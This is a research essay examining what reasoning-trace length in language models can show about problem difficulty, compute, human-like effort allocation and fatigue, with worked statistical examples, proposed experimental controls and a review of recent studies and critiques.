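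The invented table shows how this works. Score every attempt at the easy problem 1 and every attempt at the hard one 0. Of the 99 possible pairs of a right and a wrong model attempt, 56 have the right attempt on the easy problem and the wrong one on the hard problem, and 37 are ties because both attempts are at the same problem. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of (56 + 18.5)/99, or 0.75, for a score that contains nothing about any attempt. In general,

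pooled AUROC = *λ* × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − *λ*) × (AUROC between problems),

where *λ* is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. If a study has one attempt per problem, *λ* is zero, and even a very high AUROC can come entirely from recognizing which problems are easy.

Bulut then rebuilt, as closely as he could, one of these probes, which uses the model's internal numbers after only four tokens of the trace. Its original author, Joey David, had reported an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut tested his version on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. The probe scored 0.849 across all the problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, it scored 0.496, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed at chance at every later point he tested, up to 512 tokens.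 The probe's high overall score therefore came from differences between problems, not from the progress of each attempt.

This is one author's recent preprint, and the probe it examines covers one small model and only mathematics. However, the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a small average signal. A probe designed to detect only within-problem differences did slightly better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the predictive signal came from three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Wrong traces are therefore not always longer, and pooled averages would hide these cases too.

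Like a probe, a token count may predict errors across a whole benchmark largely because it tracks the difficulty of the questions. Hassid and Feng avoid this problem by comparing attempts at the same question. Their results don't conflict with Bulut's, because Bulut's probe had to predict the outcome from the first few hundred tokens, while the length of a trace is known only when it ends.

Sheng and colleagues read a model's planned length from its activations on the question. Those activations are the same for every attempt at the question, so the planned length can't explain why one attempt runs to 1,000 tokens and another to 2,000. The difference must arise while the model writes, through the random choice of tokens and the effect of those tokens on the rest of the trace.

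### Allocation after the problem is fixed

Given Wang's results, agreement with human times across problems gives little support to the allocation reading. People tend to spend time where thinking helps, but two solvers can agree about which problems take longer and still differ in when they stop.

Longer traces on failed attempts don't show that models allocate effort badly. Suppose a solver has a 30% chance of finding the answer in each minute of work, and stops when it finds the answer or after five minutes. It succeeds 83% of the time. Its successful attempts last 2.3 minutes on average and its failures always last five, so failures are longer even though the policy is sensible.

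Suppose half of the people in an experiment follow this policy and the other half quit after one minute if they have found nothing. Across everyone, successful attempts last 1.97 minutes on average and failures 1.77. The sign has flipped because half of the people left early, while the rest behaved exactly like the solver with long failures. Opposite values of *β* could therefore come from low motivation in half of the participants or fewer, rather than from a difference in how people and models judge whether more thinking will help.

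Much as in the token-price calculation, Wang treats continuing as worthwhile while the expected gain from one more step exceeds its cost. A model may run on because it overestimates the gain, because the cost of a step is close to zero, or because training rewarded long responses whether or not the length helped. Trace length alone can't distinguish these explanations. He proposes running the same model on the same problem many times with randomly assigned token budgets, and measuring how often it succeeds at each budget. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, long failures are a side effect of a policy that works. If accuracy levels off while traces keep growing, the extra text is waste.

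Bulut's paper contains something close to the first half of this experiment. He restarted two small models from scratch with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, on problems from the same set that they had not solved almost immediately. As the budget doubled each time, the share that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 19%, 45% and then 79%, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%.

Comparing these curves with how much each model writes without a limit would provide the measure of benefit needed to test the allocation reading. A model whose traces grow with difficulty, regardless of benefit, should write most on the problems it fails at any length. In Hassid's data, traces were longest on the hardest third of the problems, which slightly favours that description, but the models still solved some of those problems, and nobody had measured how much a larger token budget would have helped.

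## Which conclusions about a model's cognition can these measures support?

The table ranks eight conclusions a researcher might draw from a longer reasoning trace by how much they would have to establish beyond the trace's length. The safest is that the model used more compute, and the boldest is that it felt strain. In every row except the fourth, one model wrote more on problem A than on problem B.

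| Conclusion | What it needs | Main rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used more compute on A | A complete token count and the model's design | The service left some tokens out of its count | Well supported |
| A is harder than B for this model | Matched wording, one fixed setting, repeated runs, error rates | A trained habit of writing more on questions like A | Supported if the controls hold |
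| People will find A harder than B | A check against people's results on similar items | The question's text already gives its difficulty away | Supported as a forecast for familiar kinds of item |
| A is harder for one model than for another | Both models' accuracy | The models differ in wordiness, tokenizer and training | Token counts can't support it |
| A involves an extra stage of processing | An extra cost that stays the same when the rest of the task changes | The extra feature changes the whole trace | Rarely justified |
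| The model decided to try harder on A | A measure of what more text would gain, and a response to stakes and prices | Training or the user fixed the length | Untested |
| The model solves A the way people do | Evidence about the steps themselves | Both adapt to the same problem | Unsupported |
| The model felt effort or grew tired | A burden on the model itself | The text in the model's context explains the behaviour | No evidence |

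### What the extra tokens cost

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) treats token counts as a cost, the least ambitious way to use them. People and 14 language models played a game with a table of hidden prize values. A player pays for each value they reveal, then picks a basket of prizes, and the score is the basket's worth minus what the player paid. Some rounds included a nudge, a feature of the presentation that steers the choice without removing any options.

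When the game offered one basket as a default, people took it 88% of the time. GPT-5 took it 99% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting. More reasoning lowered that rate, and at the medium setting GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all took the default less often than people did. Cherep and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring a few strong models to a human level of sensitivity, but that it takes more compute. This conclusion holds whatever the tokens do inside the model, because generating them takes compute either way.

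Cherep and colleagues also warn that effort settings are budgets, which may not be comparable between companies. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote about as much at the low setting as at the medium one, and it behaved much the same at both. A researcher who relied on the labels would have concluded that extra reasoning had no effect on Claude, even though the model had done hardly any extra reasoning.

### Is one problem harder for the model than another?

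*KCSAT-ML* (2026) has some of the best evidence that the length of a model's output reflects how difficult a question is for models. It tested which signals predict how often models correctly answer each of 339 Korean mathematics exam questions. The number of tokens the models wrote predicted their accuracy better than any of five signals that don't depend on a model, including the share of students who got the question wrong, the points it carried and the length of its text. Token count accounted for 50% of the variation in accuracy between questions with reasoning switched off and 56% with it on.

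But the exam questions differ from one another in many ways. To find out what makes a trace longer, a researcher has to change one feature and keep the rest the same. Suppose a researcher gives one model 40 pairs of short questions. In one pair, the matched question is "A baker has 30 rolls and sells 12. How many are left?" The conflict question is "A baker has 30 rolls and sells all but 12. How many are left?" The wording still suggests subtracting 12 from 30, which now gives the wrong answer. The model averages 440 tokens on the matched questions and 620 on the conflict questions.

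The 180 extra tokens have at least five mundane explanations, so they aren't enough to conclude that the model noticed the trap, resisted the obvious answer and worked harder.

The model might use more tokens on the conflict questions because they are longer. The baker's trap needs only two extra words, but other traps need more setup. If the conflict questions average 15 words more, the researcher can add 15 neutral words to each matched question. If their average token count then rises from 440 to 500, question length accounts for about 60 of the 180-token difference. Padding can also look like a trap, so it's worth trying more than one kind of padding.

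Alternatively, the model may have learned in training to write a few lines about trick questions whenever it meets the phrase "all but", which turns up in many puzzle books. Two further sets of questions would separate the effect of the phrase from that of the conflict. A decoy sounds like a trick but is straightforward: "A baker has 30 rolls and sells exactly 12. Read carefully. How many are left?" A disguised question keeps the conflict but drops the familiar phrase: "A baker starts with 30 rolls and closes the shop with 12 on the shelf. How many are left?" If the decoys average 610 tokens and the disguised questions 450, the extra text depends on the wording, and if the figures are reversed, it depends on the conflict. A real experiment would probably give a result somewhere between the two.

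Chance is easier to deal with. Suppose that repeated traces for the same question have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, and that the true gap between conflict and matched questions varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 200. With *m* runs per question and 40 pairs,

standard error of the gap = √((2 × 300²/*m* + 200²)/40).

With one run per question, the standard error is 74 tokens, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 180 goes from about 30 to 330. With ten runs, the standard error is 38 tokens and the interval goes from about 100 to 260. A hundred runs would only reduce the standard error to 32, because repeated runs don't reduce the variation between question pairs. After ten runs or so, the researcher would gain more precision by writing more questions than by adding runs.

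The extra text may also contribute nothing to the answer. To check, the researcher can cut each trace off at every tenth of its length, make the model answer at each cut, and note when the answer stops changing, much as Ballon and colleagues did. If the answer settles after 250 tokens on the matched questions and 260 on the conflict questions, nearly all of the extra text came after the model had its answer. If it settles after 250 and 430 tokens, the extra text came before that point.

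*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conflict could make a model write text it doesn't need. A reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and when its later reasoning contradicts the guess, it tends to reflect far more than necessary. The paper reports this link in several models and kinds of task. On the baker question, a model might first guess 18, then work out the correct answer, 12, and then reconsider it several times. In that case the conflict would have caused the longer trace, even though the question didn't require it.

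The last explanation is how strongly training or the effort setting discourages the model from using more tokens. At a low setting, the model might write 210 tokens on the conflict questions and get 60% right, but write 260 on the matched questions and get 98% right. The conflict questions would then have shorter traces even though they are harder. GPT-5.4 showed a reversal like this on the reworded puzzles. The researcher should therefore run every setting, check that the settings change the length of the traces, and record accuracy at each one. It would be even better to impose fixed token budgets and find how many tokens each kind of question needs for 90% accuracy, since that number doesn't depend on where the model chooses to stop.

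If a gap remains after all five controls, token counts can support the conclusion that conflict questions of this kind are harder for this model.

### Predicting what people find hard

Exam boards need to know how hard a question is before they use it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to slip new questions unscored into real exams and analyse the answers. In the older approach, a question's difficulty is just the proportion of people who get it right. Item response theory instead estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form,

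probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>).

A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a question one unit harder brings that down to 27%.

Field testing questions is slow and expensive, so researchers try to predict their difficulty without it. *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Epi2Diff, a framework that divides a reasoning trace into stretches called cognitive episodes and uses them to predict how hard the question is for people. On tests drawn from the SAT, the American college admission exam, it did 8.1% better on average than language models trained directly to predict difficulty (a relative gain, so a score of 0.60 would become about 0.65). On harder questions the traces were longer, but they also went back over the work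 more and spent more of their text carrying out the solution, so a token count alone would have missed part of the signal.

None of this requires a claim about effort, despite the word "cognitive" in the title. An exam board could use the predictions whatever they were based on, provided that they were right about new questions. The more relevant worry is that the question's text alone might have been enough to make them. Bulut's score, which uses only a model's other attempts at the same question, did better on Llama-3.3-70B's answers to graduate-level science questions, with an AUROC of 0.917, than on DeepSeek-R1's. A trace-based method therefore has to beat a baseline that doesn't use the trace. Epi2Diff beat methods that learned from the questions themselves, which suggests that the traces add something.

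Trace length alone is also related to human performance. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people were less accurate on everyday reasoning questions for which DeepSeek-R1 produced longer traces (*p* = 0.001), after controlling for the category of question, the type of prompt and the answer preferences of another model, Google's Gemma 3. The difference was small, with a coefficient of −0.027 per unit of log length. If those are natural logarithms and accuracy runs from 0 to 1, a trace twice as long goes with human accuracy about two percentage points lower.

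Even a rough forecast based on trace length can be useful. In Davidson's *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, participants took 26% to 39% longer on the fifth of pairs of posts where a model wrote the most than on the fifth where it wrote the least. The models picked the same post as the person in 51% to 63% of the pairs with long traces, compared with 75% to 95% of the pairs with the shortest traces. Guessing would give 50%. A moderation team could reasonably send the long-trace cases to a human.

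Such forecasts hold only for models and material similar to those the researchers tested. Trace length predicted people's response times poorly on Chen and colleagues' invented words.

### Comparing two models

Developers publish the sizes of the open models Davidson used, so the models' compute can be compared. On the same pairs of posts, Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 2,101 tokens and Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL averaged 414, about a fifth as many. Qwen uses about 9 billion parameters for each token and Kimi-VL about 3 billion, so Qwen's traces took roughly 15 times as much arithmetic, ignoring attention and image processing.

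As in the comparison with o3, this doesn't show that the posts were harder for Qwen. Comparing the percentage by which each model's traces grow from easy to hard problems doesn't solve this either. Suppose one model opens every trace with 400 tokens of routine text and another starts reasoning immediately. If both need 100 tokens of reasoning for an easy problem and 200 for a hard one, the first model's traces grow by 20% and the second's double, even though the problems demand the same of both.

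Trace length that stays constant as questions get harder is also difficult to interpret. *m2sv* (2026) tests models on spatial questions that require them to relate a map to a street-level view, and sorts the questions by how long people take to answer them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more at each step up in difficulty, while a small Qwen model fine-tuned for the task wrote short traces of nearly constant length. *m2sv* describes this as a loss of "adaptive reasoning depth", yet also reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy. The constant length could mean that the model no longer adjusts its work to the difficulty, or that training taught it one short routine that works. Trace length can't distinguish between these explanations, but accuracy at each level of difficulty would help.

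### Can subtraction uncover a hidden stage?

The conflict questions take 180 more tokens than the matched ones (620 against 440). Donders might have read that difference as the length of a stage that detects and resolves the conflict, but this would require it to stay about the same whatever else the question asks. The researcher could test this by adding a second step to every question, such as "He packs the remaining rolls in threes. How many packs does he make?" Suppose that this raises the matched questions from 440 tokens to 700. If resolving the conflict is a separate stage, the conflict questions should rise from 620 to about 880. If the conflict lengthens the whole trace in proportion, they should rise to about 990. Zhang and colleagues found that the tokens for two joined problems are far from the sum of the tokens for each, so it would be unwise to assume the first result.

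The best-known subtraction of this kind concerns bias. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. White faces share a key with pleasant words in one block, and Black faces do in another. Many people are slower in the second block, and psychologists take the difference as a sign of an automatic association. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapted the test for five reasoning models. A prompt might tell the model always to categorize men as related to career and women as related to family, then ask where "Steve" belongs. The incompatible version reverses the instruction. Lee and Lai compared the number of reasoning tokens in the two versions across ten such tests and 20 phrasings of the prompt.

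Both versions of the question contain the same words in a different arrangement, so its length can't explain the results. On the flowers-and-insects and the instruments-and-weapons tests, all five models wrote more under the incompatible instruction. Across the tests, OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average under that instruction. OpenAI reports the model's tokens only in blocks of 64, which blurs small differences but couldn't produce an effect that size over thousands of requests.

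Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote fewer tokens under the incompatible instruction on seven of the ten tests, including all those about race and gender. On the men-and-career test, the difference was 67 tokens. An extra stage of processing couldn't by itself shorten the trace, so the instruction must have changed something else about it. Lee and Lai suspect that safety training caused the reversal. Claude discussed the task's relevance to bias in most of its traces and often named the test. But it named the test nearly three times as often under the incompatible instruction, where its traces were shorter, so they don't think that recognizing the test explains the reversal.

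Claude refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of those refusals came under the compatible instruction, while 85% of o3-mini's refusals came under the incompatible one. Lee and Lai left refusals out because they were much longer than ordinary answers. Excluding them made o3-mini's bias estimates smaller and limited the comparison to the requests that each model answered, which differ between the compatible and incompatible versions.

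For the four other models, the results support the modest conclusion that instructions running against a common association usually lengthen the trace. Asking the models to file men under "blue" and women under "green" could test whether the association matters or only the oddness of the instruction. Error rates would help show whether the incompatible version was harder.

Calling the pattern "implicit" bias is harder to defend, and Lee and Lai themselves write "implicit bias-like". The human test is informative because it forces people to respond before they can reflect. The models had no time pressure, and they do most of their reflecting in the reasoning trace. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' answers instead of trace length and found that turning reasoning on reduced bias by up to 91% in some settings.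 The extra tokens could therefore come from a model overcoming a stereotype, and a longer trace could go with a less biased answer.

### A decision to try harder

If the model decided to try harder on the conflict questions, it should try less hard when less is at stake. The baker experiment can test this if each question opens with "This question is worth 1 point" or "This question is worth 9 points" and the model loses a point for every 200 tokens. The researcher would already know from the fixed budgets how much extra text improves accuracy on each kind of question. A model that allocates its tokens sensibly should write more for 9 points than for 1, mainly on the questions where more text helps.

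The model may instead have learned to write more when a prompt sounds important. A control could keep the number but remove the stakes ("This is question 9"). A model that passed this control would meet the same standard as the chess players, which is enough to support the interpretation that it allocates effort.

The game in the nudge study comes close to this design, since players give up points to uncover information that has a measurable value. Some models did this poorly. GPT-4o mini often uncovered whole rows or columns, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely uncovered anything. When no default was offered, GPT-5 averaged 167 points and people averaged 161, so at least one model gathers information about as well as people do when the rules state how many points it takes. The models lost no points for reasoning, so the game doesn't show whether they would economize on it. Until someone runs such a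 test, the simpler explanation of most differences in trace length is that training and the user's chosen setting fixed how much the model writes on a given kind of question. Wang's finding that models keep writing when they fail, while people tend to stop, also gives little support to the view that trace length reflects human-like control.

### The bird and the car

Marin Dujmović objected to the study by de Varda's team in a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* titled *No deep insights into the alignment between human and deep learning reasoning processes*. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Dujmović compares a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing an algorithm. Journey times could illustrate the analogy, since a pigeon and a delivery van both take longer on longer journeys. Their times would correlate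 strongly even though wings and engines have almost nothing in common.

In their reply, *The alignment in cost between human and model reasoning is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining*, de Varda's team defend the alignment at the rational level and make no claim about the algorithmic level.

An explanation at the algorithmic level gives the steps a system takes and the form in which it holds information. For example, one person solves 47 + 38 by adding the units and carrying, while another uses a different algorithm, adding 50 and 38 and subtracting 3. An explanation at the rational level describes what a system with limited resources should do to get good answers efficiently, regardless of the steps it takes. Both people should spend longer on 4,387 × 962 because they wouldn't reach the answer if they stopped early. Davidson argues that systems that differ inside can allocate effort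 in similar ways if each adapts to the structure of the task.

The correlation between people and models does need an explanation. A pigeon's and a van's travel times over the same routes also correlate, because both depend on distance. Comparing the times could show that distance matters, but not how the pigeon or the van moves. Similarly, the match between people and models may mostly be evidence about the problems.

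The rational-level claim that people and models use their resources sensibly also requires measuring the resources used and the benefits gained, as Russek and colleagues did for chess players. Nobody has done this for the models in these comparisons. The correlations show only that the same features of problems lengthen both people's response times and models' traces.

Retreating to the rational level also means giving up a conclusion that the original article drew. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, point out that de Varda's team took their findings to challenge the view that human-like thinking needs a symbolic architecture, meaning one with built-in rules for manipulating symbols. Whether a system has such an architecture depends on how it works inside. A short program that adds digit by digit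 and logs each step would also produce longer logs for harder sums, and the log lengths would correlate with human times. Since the correlation can come from a model without built-in symbolic rules or from a program made only of such rules, it can't show which kind of system people are.

Hu and Wang accept Dujmović's point but think their own results strengthen the case for the alignment. They argue that a coincidence between unrelated processes would not be expected to survive an intervention, and that the match with people stayed the same at all three effort settings. But the settings barely changed the traces, so they were hardly an intervention. The bird-and-car objection also doesn't depend on coincidence. The pigeon's travel times and the van's would still be correlated if the van got a new engine, because the distances would be the same.

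Better evidence would come from problems that should be much harder for one mechanism than for the other. Invented words may be an example, since a tokenizer can destroy the cues that a human reader uses.

Researchers can also look directly at how people and models reach their choices. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar et al., 2026) fitted the same cognitive model to the behaviour of both. Reasoning brought language models closer to people in how they accumulate evidence and turn beliefs into choices, but a gap remained in how they gather information. In the nudge study, people earned 175 points when the game offered them a default, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. However, people accepted the default 88% of the time and GPT-4o accepted it every time, a difference that comparing scores alone would have missed.

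Guiomar's result is the more encouraging for anyone looking for a shared mechanism, because it comes from comparing parts of the process separately and finding that some match, but the evidence is still behavioural. Gjølbye and colleagues have published about three terabytes of traces, with the hidden states behind them, from matched models with and without reasoning training. Researchers could use these to look for particular steps inside a model. A claim about a shared mechanism would also need similarly detailed data from people on the same problems.

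### Felt effort and fatigue

Someone who has done sums for three hours slows down, makes more mistakes and recovers after a rest. Similarly, a model's answers can get worse and its reasoning traces more rambling over a long conversation, and a user might say that the model is getting tired.

The rival explanation is that the accumulated text interferes with later answers, as it did in Feng and colleagues' experiment, where deleting an abandoned approach improved what followed. A researcher can compare the two explanations by pasting the entire conversation, including any hidden reasoning that the model could still see, into a fresh session and asking the next question there. A standard model that reads a transcript ends up in the same internal state as one that wrote it, apart from tiny numerical differences. The new session should therefore do just as badly, although it has done none of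 the work, whereas a person who reads a transcript of someone else's three hours of sums doesn't acquire their fatigue.

A standard model can't carry fatigue from one conversation to the next, because its weights don't change between requests. Cherep and colleagues note that models lack the computational limits that biology imposes on people, and these limits are a large part of why psychologists expect people to find thinking burdensome.

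Token counts, compute and response latency give no evidence about whether a model feels effort while producing an answer, because all three would be the same whether or not anything in the model found the work burdensome.
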